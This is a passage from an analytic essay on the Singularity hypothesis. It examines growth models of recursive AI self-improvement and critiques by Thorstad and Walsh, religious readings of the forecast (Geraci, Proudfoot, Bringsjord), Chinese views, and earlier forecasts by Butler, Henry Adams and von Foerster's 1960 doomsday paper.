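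To see what separates the two outcomes, suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. The machines work twice as fast after every doubling, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the last.

| k | Years taken by the first four doublings | Years to a thousandfold increase | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 | infinite after 4 years |
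| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 | infinite after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | exponential growth |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2,046 | ever slower growth |

When k is 1.5, each improvement is harder to find than the last, but growth is still runaway. The threshold is k = 2, where the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed.

Economists usually express the same condition in terms of total research. Let R be all the research done so far and S the level of the software, meaning how much research it can do in a year on a fixed stock of computers. If S = Rʳ and the software does all the research, then R grows at the rate

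dR/dt = Rʳ.

If r is greater than 1, doubling the research input more than doubles the software level, and growth is hyperbolic. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls towards zero. A k of 1.5 corresponds to an r of about 1.7, and a k of 4 to an r of 0.5. Yudkowsky's later report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* concerns the same question, whether a process that reinvests its gains in intelligence will "die out or blow up".

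Whether r is above 1 for AI research is an empirical question, and r could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. The formula also assumes that research needs only thought. If research also needs new factories, human approval or experiments that take months, growth can stall even if r is high.

### Are the gains large enough?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect such growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs much more support than a proof that such growth is physically possible.

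Thorstad's second reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more people and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of its research. Thorstad adds that machines would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

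This is good evidence that returns diminish, but the table shows that the loop can still run away if they diminish slowly enough. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means that each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. This gives a k of 1.14, well below 2. If chips had designed their own successors, and had become better at it in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have accelerated sharply. Thorstad himself notes that many arguments for the hypothesis already allow for falling research productivity.

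His more damaging point is that abilities do not rise in proportion to transistors. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If the ability to design chips also rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of transistors, the percentage gain would keep shrinking. Once it fell below 14%, each doubling would take longer than the last.

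How much this proves depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had already conceded that the result depends on the scale, a point Walsh later made, and he asks only for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence. But the right measure for the loop is how quickly a system can improve its successor, and we can learn little about that from chess ratings or weather forecasts. Thorstad can fairly reply that it is up to those who predict exponential growth to produce the measure.

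### Intelligence and the ability to improve it

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He criticises Chalmers for assuming that once machine learning has produced an AI, someone will soon improve the learning algorithm. Learning algorithms often stop improving on a task however much they are adjusted, and programs that got better at recognizing speech did not get better at designing learning algorithms. He thinks people also learn particular skills much more easily than they learn how to learn. He was describing the systems of 2016, which did not write software. AI now does some of the work of building AI, under human direction. His distinction remains useful because a program could do a great deal of routine coding without finding a better way to learn.

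Thorstad finds the same gap in the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects. As an example, he said the difference between what the computing pioneer Alan Turing designed and what an average person designed was the difference "between a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms are convincing and leave the thesis with little direct support.

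Yudkowsky looked for evidence in evolution instead. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he interprets the growth of hominid brains as a sign that additional brain tissue became increasingly worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved. This evidence covers a much longer period than Turing's career, but it concerns reproductive success, which is a poor guide to how well a mind can redesign itself.

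Walsh also questions whether the human level is a special threshold. Human intelligence may not be enough to design AI+, and the first AI+ may not be intelligent enough to start an explosion. He argues that anyone who assumes otherwise is assuming the conclusion. Chalmers supports the assumption with evidence that people can simulate physical systems and improve on them, but he calls this only a prima facie case. If the threshold were higher, people would have to keep improving machines themselves until the machines reached it.

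### Bottlenecks and limits

A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the algorithm would be only ten times faster. He thinks self-improvement will run into similar limits, since better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to an explosion that takes days, but a weaker one to an explosion that takes decades, which would leave time to build factories. Even a tenfold increase in the speed of research would be a very large change.

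His remaining objection concerns physical limits. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature stop when resources run out, but expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+. He counts a shortage of resources among the defeaters, so a shortage would not refute his argument. But someone could accept the whole argument and still expect no superintelligence, because they think resources will run out first.

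Walsh adds mathematical limits. The work needed to solve some problems grows faster than exponentially with their size, so even exponential improvements in computers would not keep up, and no computer, however fast, can solve undecidable problems. He allows that programs often find good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case. Humans face these limits too, so they do not show that machines must stop near our level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper bound of intelligence. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to put the bound at the human level, but sees little reason to put it far above us either.

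### How much growth the argument needs

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Thorstad takes the hypothesis to require sustained exponential or even hyperbolic growth, and often has in mind the model in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a system, its optimization power, by how strongly the system resists improvement, its recalcitrance:

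rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

He supposes that constant human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, roughly the past rate of improvement from hardware and software combined. For constant effort to produce constant percentage growth, recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to capability. When the system then adds its own effort, which rises with its capability, growth becomes hyperbolic. Capability doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

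*Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an outline of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his answer to this step. Over the last fifty years, better hardware has brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence, so he thinks recalcitrance has been rising. The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research shows that effort was not constant either. Bostrom's figure of 18 months therefore has little support.

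Chalmers's definition of a singularity is much less demanding. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries on his article, defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. The percentage rate of growth does not have to rise. With two generations a year and a 10% gain in each, machines would become a hundred times as intelligent in about 25 years, which fits his time frame of "within decades". Even the growth in the exponential row of the table, a thousandfold increase in 20 years, would be enough.

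It would still take 49 gains in a row without any decline, and Thorstad doubts that growth lasts so long. He points to world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model, a hyperbola fitted to population growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population growth is also a feedback loop, since more people have more children, and it slowed without catastrophe.

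One such case cannot show that machine intelligence will level off before it far exceeds ours, and Thorstad does not say it must. Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the working paper, but he calls them "undersupported" in the published version. He concludes that we should give the hypothesis a low probability until someone makes a better case for it. Chalmers concludes that we should take it very seriously, and he thinks even a small chance of a singularity would justify this. A reader who puts the chance at 5% could accept both conclusions, though Chalmers plainly thinks the chance is higher.

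## The Singularity read as religion

In the books that made the Singularity popular, Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to escape death by uploading their minds, which means copying them into computers. They also expect future minds to bring back the dead as simulations. The trend and self-improvement arguments could both be right without anyone living forever. Scholars of religion find the combination of immortality and resurrection familiar.

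Scholars who call the Singularity religious can mean three things. The forecast may resemble religious prophecy in form. It may derive from the ideas of religious thinkers, passed on through people who read one another's work. Or it may meet the same psychological needs as religion, for example by easing the fear of death. Writers often conflate these claims, but two ideas can be similar without sharing an origin, and an idea with no religious origin can still comfort people.

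### Geraci's comparison

The case that the Singularity resembles religion owes most to Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. Believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI, and developed the comparison in a 2010 book of the same title. Geraci and Robinson's later summary, *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), adds a fourth feature, the division of the world into two opposed parts.

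The ancient texts include Paul's letters, the Book of Revelation, and the Jewish works 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. For modern texts, Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) relies mainly on two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Divided world | good against evil | mind against body, machine against biology |
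| Alienation | good people suffer under evil forces | people learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| New world | God's kingdom, free of all evil | cyberspace, and finally a universe turned into thinking matter |
| Transformed humans | glorified, angelic bodies | uploaded minds, with the dead restored as replicas |
| Certainty | God has ordained it | the evolution of technology makes it inevitable |
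| Two stages | Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years, then the New Jerusalem replaces it | technology makes a paradise on Earth, then machine life replaces biological life |

Some of the parallels with religion are close. Moravec wrote that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst part of a person's death. He compared the first stage, in which robots do the work and people live in comfortable tribes, to the Garden of Eden. The resurrection of the dead is the most striking parallel, because someone who only wanted to forecast computing power would have no reason to include it.

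Other matches are looser. Slow memory has little in common with persecution by the wicked. Geraci's list also has no modern counterpart for Revelation's last judgement, in which God rewards some people and condemns others. Moravec warned that "superintelligence is not perfection", so his future is not quite a heaven. The writers in Geraci's group don't all agree, either. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

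Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. He found the pattern in hindsight, and a reader who knows what to look for can find parallels between many pairs of stories. Still, six matches make the comparison more than a loose metaphor, and it has held up well as a description of these particular books. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same promises in the present decade, that technology will mend a broken world, lengthen the body's life and free the mind from the body.

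### Among the roboticists

Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, to see whether people who build robots believe the Singularity's apocalyptic promises. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few students had met the ideas in science fiction. Geraci concludes that robotics research in the West mostly does not depend on these promises and does not need to.

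Geraci found more interest among hobbyists. In a survey that the website robots.net and others promoted, 30% of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of the books in question. The respondents chose to take part and may not have believed what they read, so the figure shows only that the ideas were in circulation. For computer science, Geraci quotes the impression of one critic, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who complained that Singularity books were as common in the departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

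In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. Geraci treats the report as a sign that engineers took the subject seriously. But he also reports that most contributors agreed a computer could in principle equal the brain, and that almost all of them thought this was centuries away. They treated the Singularity as a technical claim and judged it premature. The fieldwork shows that apocalyptic literature has many readers in and around the profession, but it does not show that the profession works from faith.

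### Lines of descent

A claim that the Singularity descends from religious ideas needs evidence that one person took an idea from another. The historian David Noble supplied a long historical background for such a claim in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued, as Geraci notes, that Western technology often grew out of religious projects, including Christian millenarianism (the expectation that a perfected world will soon replace this one) and the wish to regain the perfection that Adam lost. An essay from the Oxford Martin School gives the early example of Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar who tried to develop an elixir to bring about the resurrection. Most Christians expected God to raise the dead, but from the Middle Ages onwards some thought that people could do it themselves through science.

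*The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* traces another old theme, that humans can become God or godlike, from Paul and Luther through Hegel to Kurzweil. According to the paper, believers in a posthuman future draw on this tradition "wittingly or unwittingly". That claim is very hard to test, because writers who borrow unwittingly do not cite their sources. These long histories show that the hope of perfecting humanity by technical means was available in the West for centuries, but not how it reached Moravec.

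Writers who want a more exact route usually name three people.

- Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, taught that the common task of humanity was to raise its ancestors from the dead by scientific means. He guided the reading of the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who became a pioneer of rocket theory. This gives Fedorov a documented link to spaceflight. His link to computing is much weaker, because his main work appeared in Russian after his death and neither Moravec's argument nor Kurzweil's needs anything from it.
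- Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution was covering the Earth with a layer of thought, the noosphere, and was moving towards a final unity that he called the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler took over the name for his own theory, in which the Omega Point is God and gives people immortality because it loves them. Here the borrowing is open.
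- J. D. Bernal, a British physicist and communist, imagined in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that people would exchange their bodies for machines and join their brains into a compound mind. This is the closest of the three to Moravec in content. Bernal took his title from Christian tradition, but he was writing as a materialist.

Teilhard is also linked to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, by the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley published an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957 and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main work two years later. Teilhard still has readers, and the writer Robert Wright takes up the noosphere in his 2026 book on AI, according to Sinica's *But China!*, a podcast interview with him.

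This movement is difficult to connect to the authors Geraci studied. Moravec, Kurzweil, Tipler and Marvin Minsky argued from cybernetics, the theory of control and communication in animals and machines, and did not refer to the transhumanists or their themes before the early 2000s. Cybernetics also offers another explanation for their dislike of the body. *Virtual Immortality*, by the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger, examines the philosophical and historical background of these promises. In the view he studies, humans are obsolete because they process information inefficiently and are badly suited to crossing outer space. These are engineering objections and do not require a doctrine of sin.

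The evidence for descent is good for Tipler, suggestive for the wider movement and thin for Moravec and Kurzweil. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks the influence is obvious anyway, since even a firm atheist grows up surrounded by the idea of an afterlife. He may be right, but such an influence would come from the surrounding culture and could not be traced from one named reader to the next.

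### The fear of death

In 2012, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hopes of Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom with traditional hopes of resurrection, and used terror management theory to explain why both attract people. According to this psychological theory, people cope with the knowledge that they will die by holding on to beliefs that promise some kind of survival. Kurzweil gives her explanation some support by rejecting the idea that death gives meaning to life, which he calls the "deathist meme".

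The explanation is plausible, but a theory about people in general does not establish why some of them expect a Singularity. To establish that, researchers would have to show that people who fear death more are more likely to believe in uploading, or to expect it within their lifetimes. The theory also fits only the hopeful version of the forecast, because expecting superintelligence to kill everyone offers no such comfort.

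Geraci makes the broader claim that transhumanist groups function as religions, because they give their members meaning, a community and a sense of transcendence. He relies on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. But this definition would also cover a debate about whether apes should have legal rights, since that concerns what it means to be human in relation to other beings, and few people would call such a debate religious.

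Proudfoot also asked whether uploading a mind could give a person eternal life. Moravec and Kurzweil think a person is a pattern of information, so whoever has the pattern is that person. But suppose a technician makes two copies of Anna's mind. If each copy is Anna, the copies are the same person, yet there are two of them and they will lead different lives. If neither is Anna, making only one copy would not have saved her either, because the existence of a second copy cannot affect who the first one is. A believer can answer, with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that identity is not what matters and that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival, but that is a much less attractive promise than eternal life.

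Heylighen dismisses the puzzle as nitpicking, because everyday identity is vague and a person changes almost completely in forty years. He thinks continuity is what matters, and that a copy made decades after death would lack it, along with the person's body and surroundings. He allows that someone might keep continuity by replacing parts of the body gradually. Neither writer's objection counts against the forecast of superintelligence, since machines could surpass humans in every respect and still be unable to save anyone from death. Proudfoot says that her explanation of the belief does not falsify the hypothesis.

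### Belief without sufficient argument

Also in 2012, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that believers in the Singularity are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith. Their criticism concerned the grounds for the belief rather than its resemblance to scripture or whom it comforts.

Bringsjord and his colleagues began with a class of events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time. The miracles of Christianity are the standard examples in Western philosophy, and the Singularity also qualifies, whether or not it is religious. Belief in such an event can be justified by a deductive argument from secure premises or by good empirical evidence, and they held that the case for the Singularity provides neither. They found Chalmers's first premise, that people will create AI, insecure. Human minds might, for all anyone can prove, be more powerful than any ordinary computer.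 If they were, and if people could build only ordinary computers, AI would never reach the human level. Bringsjord and his colleagues concluded that people who expect the Singularity do so without adequate reason, but not that it will never happen.

Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the hypothesis, replied that decades of cognitive science favour the view that the brain is a kind of parallel computer, and that the mere possibility of this view being wrong is a poor reason to doubt it. Vinge replied that forecasters can rarely combine strict argument with experiment as laboratory scientists do, so they have to describe several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He accepted that some people in the field might be acting partly on faith, but thought this was not a bad thing in an entrepreneur.

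Vinge's reply is stronger because it shows that a belief can fall short of proof without resting on faith. Someone who gives each of Chalmers's three premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the conclusion at 0.8³, or about 51%. Someone who gives each premise 40% should put it at about 6%. Neither is a fideist, because both are reasoning from uncertain premises. But the charge of fideism fits anyone who calls the Singularity inevitable on the same evidence.

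More evidence has also appeared since 2012. Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed as a milestone a program that could write other programs when given a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought the computers of the day could probably manage it. Language models now do this routinely, which is the kind of sign Vinge proposed to watch for, though it is not superintelligence.

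### Japan and China

If the Singularity is mainly a Christian inheritance, people in countries with other religious traditions should imagine intelligent machines differently. Geraci used Japan as a rough test of this. In Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though Geraci warns that this is less significant than it seems, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has it. Geraci concludes that people can give robots a sacred place without expecting an apocalypse.

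In October 2026 Annalee Newitz made a similar comparison with China in *New Scientist*. According to a Russian summary by 72news.ru, Newitz thinks Bostrom's idea of superintelligence repeats a Christian picture of the world, in which an almighty God rules through priests. The Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no such God and that its deities are more like powerful neighbours with official duties, so people in China tend to imagine AI as a tool, an official, a helper or a member of the family. Chen thinks Americans ask who will save or condemn them, while Chinese people most fear being late for another industrial revolution.

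Public opinion fits the contrast. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a 2026 Stanford report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. But the article attributes this to memories of the mass layoffs of the 1990s, which can make optimism and fear look alike from outside. Chen's own account also mixes religious and economic causes, since the fear of arriving late comes from China's economic history and would make sense under any religion. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has suggested a third cause, that Chinese AI may not yet be advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American companies.

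Chinese officials fit the contrast less neatly. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Beijing has rejected American warnings as "fearmongering" and worries more immediately that people will use AI to tear society apart. Yet Mint's *AI race* points out that the government, in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether it could exceed human control. This warning from an officially atheist state is close to the self-improvement argument. Officials may have picked up the worry from the Western debate, so the case does not prove that people would arrive at it independently, but it does show that the worry makes sense to people who have no stake in a Christian apocalypse.

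The hope of immortality also appears outside Christianity. Zhange Ni's *Reimagining Daoist Alchemy, Decolonizing Transhumanism* studies a recent genre of Chinese fantasy whose heroes pursue immortality by combining Daoist alchemy with modern science. Both halves of the Singularity story, the runaway machine and the escape from death, therefore have an audience in China. The habit of joining them in a single event that saves or condemns everyone seems more distinctively Western.

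### How believers answer

Kurzweil has called the work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion, and Geraci credits him and Moravec with honesty about the religious side of their ideas. A briefing from CTNS, a centre for theology and science, quotes Kurzweil's statement that merging with superintelligence is the core of his definition of the Singularity. That definition centres on the transformation of human beings, which is where Geraci's comparison is strongest. The same briefing quotes the theologian William Grassie, who calls the movement "a kind of secular religion" with its own vision of the end times.

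Others separate the forecast from religious belief. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, writes in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the Singularity is not in itself a religion and is compatible with religious views. Bostrom dropped the word "Singularity" in *Superintelligence* because it had acquired utopian and almost millenarian overtones unrelated to his argument. Critics still make the comparison with religion, as Newitz's column shows, but without the word they have to say which part of the argument they think is religious.

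Geraci thinks the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence how the public sees robots and which research gets funded. He wants their religious content out in the open so that people can debate it. He does not offer his reading as a refutation, and he does not address whether a religious origin is a reason to consider the forecast less likely.

The religious reading also fits some versions of the forecast much better than others. Good's three steps from machine design to an intelligence explosion do not involve a soul, escape from the body or resurrection, and neither do Chalmers's premises. Chalmers's defeaters, the conditions that could prevent the explosion, include a lack of interest, which could not stop a history that God has ordained. The self-improvement argument does share with apocalyptic texts a sudden break with the past and a being far greater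 than humans, but Good gave no assurance that the machine would be docile.

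## The Singularity read as a recurring forecast

Historians, and others who use historical evidence, compare the Singularity with what earlier writers expected of steam, electricity and the atom, rather than with scripture. They argue that the same forecast returns with each leading technology, and that its content follows the machines, sciences and fears of the time. The best way to judge their evidence is to examine a few of the forecasts in detail.

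### Butler's successors to humanity

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in the province and later became a novelist. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before, and Butler applied its idea to the machinery of the steam age. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on machines and evolution in the nineteenth century, summarizes his argument that machines had developed much faster than animals or plants and that engineers were giving them more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power". Butler asked what kind of creature would rule the earth after humans, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", in a passage that History of Information reprints.

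Butler thus had two of the Singularity's ingredients in 1863: machines that surpass people and improvement that far outpaces biological evolution. He did not have Good's loop, because in the letter people improve the machines, giving them a little more power every day, so nothing makes the process accelerate by itself. He also gave no date. He later worked the idea into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and readers have never fully agreed on how seriously he meant it.

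### Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate how fast progress was accelerating. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count him among the forerunners of the Singularity whom most accounts overlook. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, Adams (1904) used coal to measure the progress of society. By his rough estimate, the useful power that the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. He thought that engines got three or four times as much power from a ton in 1900 as in 1840, which implies that the tonnage rose about 16- to 21-fold. He checked the doubling rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

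He had no such figures for earlier centuries and assumed a doubling every 25 or 50 years, but he was more interested in the future. If the pace since 1800 continued, he wrote, every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power" and would think in ways that earlier minds could not imagine. To keep up, the human mind "would need to jump". This is close to Vinge's horizon, but Adams expected people to change and did not imagine thinking machines. His fears also reflected his time. He was living in Paris, where anarchists had attacked officials with bombs, and he calculated that the bombs too would double in force and number every ten years.

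Ten more doublings would have multiplied power by about a thousand, as Adams thought the previous ten had done, but would not have made it "unlimited". World energy use grew roughly tenfold over the twentieth century. To get from steep growth to unlimited power, Adams assumed a new source of energy. Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* recounts that he expected coal to run short eventually, but that the dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 made him anticipate "infinite costless energy within a generation". A dynamo only converts power that coal or falling water supplies, so this was a hope rather than a deduction. Then physicists discovered radium, and Adams concluded that energy was going to waste in every atom.

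Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, went further and calculated when the acceleration would end. He borrowed his terms from the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances change from one phase to another, as ice turns to water and water to steam. Adams supposed that human thought goes through phases too. He first tried to describe its motion by the law of gravity, using a comet that had swung round the sun in 1843. But the comet sped up much too slowly to match a society whose power had grown a thousandfold in a century. So he turned to what he called the electric law of squares. Each phase moves at the square of the speed of the phase before, and lasts for the square root of its length in years:

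- the religious phase, 300² = 90,000 years, ending in 1600;
- the mechanical phase, 300 years, from Galileo's time to 1900;
- the electric phase, √300 or about 17.5 years, ending in 1917;
- the ethereal phase, √17.5 or about 4 years, ending in 1921.

Adams predicted that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He allowed that a physicist might want to extend the mechanical phase by a century, so that it lasted 400 years and ended in 2000. The electric phase would then last √400 = 20 years and the ethereal phase √20, or about four and a half, moving the final date to about 2025. He thought the change trivial because the last phase was almost the same length in both cases. He was not sure what would follow. Society might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale.

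The date of 2025 has no basis, however uncanny it looks now, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If Adams had measured the mechanical phase as 3 centuries, the same rule would have ended the last phase in about 2205. If he had measured it as 3,600 months, the end would have come in 1905, before he wrote the essay. The rule also never leads to an end. Repeated square roots of 300 run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on towards 1, so every later phase would last more than a year and the series would go on forever. Adams chose to stop at the fourth phase. He had admitted in the 1904 chapter that any other formula "would do as well". The name of the final phase also dates the forecast. Physicists still talked about the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, but Einstein had shown in 1905 that they could do without it.

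Adams was one of many who expected a new world from electricity. In "The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution" (1970), the communication scholars James Carey and John Quirk described writers' promises that electricity would move industry out of crowded cities, repair the landscape that steam had ruined, and bring people together in peace. Carey and Quirk heard the same promises in the 1960s about computers and television, although electric power had helped large organizations at least as much as small communities. The hope that technology would bring peace is older than these promises. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Benjamin Franklin watched the first hot-air balloons and hoped that war from the air would convince rulers of "the folly of wars".

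These promises support the first part of the historians' claim better than Adams's arithmetic does, because so many people made them in such similar words. But they were about a better society, and a disappointed hope that electricity would bring peace is quite different from a false forecast that machines would outthink people.

### The year of infinite population

The next case has a much better formula, which did quite well for four decades, though Thorstad cites it as a warning against expecting growth to continue. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, begins with the S-curve that a fruit fly population follows as it fills a milk bottle. Von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, and his two colleagues thought that humans were different because they can communicate. In their account, people form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in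 a game against nature. More people make the coalition stronger, so the growth rate per head rises with the population.

With N for the number of people and t for the year, they assumed that

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

which has the solution

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

The population becomes infinite in the year t₀. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found

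N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The typical error was about 7%. The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since their margin of error was five and a half years either way. Because k is almost 1, the formula implies that the population doubles whenever half of the remaining time has passed.

| Year | Yearly growth rate by the formula | Population by the formula | Actual population |
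|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 14% | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26% | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion |

The actual figures for 1960, 2000 and 2020 are rounded United Nations estimates, and the last figure comes from the World Bank. Forty years after publication, the formula's population figure was about 12% too high, an accuracy few long-range forecasts can match. Twenty years later, it was too high by a factor of more than three. By then the formula required the population to double in three and a half years, which is biologically impossible however much food people have.

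Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, examined when population growth stopped following a hyperbola. He plotted 1/N, the inverse of the population, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. Yakovenko explains this using the growth time, the time in which a population would multiply by about 2.7 at its current rate. On a hyperbola the growth time always equals the time left before the singularity, so a hundred years before the singularity it is 100 years. Once the growth time shrinks to the length of a human life, he argues, growth cannot keep accelerating. He compares this to turbulence, in which a pattern that holds for large eddies breaks down at very small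 scales.

That explains why the curve eventually had to bend, but the immediate cause was that people began to have fewer children than they could feed. Yakovenko's forecast that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then fall steeply is also doubtful. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. When he wrote, world population was growing by roughly 70 million a year. Starting from his figure of 8.06 billion for 2023, it would pass his maximum by about 2026 unless growth slowed sharply.

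His other finding is a more serious problem for the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that their equation had held for two thousand years, so that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko finds that the fast hyperbola began only around 1700. Earlier data fit a slower curve that reaches infinity in 3130. Of the three rulers, only Napoleon lived late enough to see the trend that led to 2026. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and in his data population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step from 1700 to 2000.

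The 1960 paper made a conditional forecast rather than a prophecy in Popper's sense, because its subtitle states the condition that the population "grows as it has grown". Von Foerster and colleagues wanted that condition to fail, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just above two children, much as a thermostat holds a temperature. Coalitions, games against nature and feedback control were fashionable ideas in 1960, and fear of overpopulation was widespread, so the paper is a good example of a forecast whose content reflects its era. Birth rates then fell in most of the world, largely without such a mechanism.

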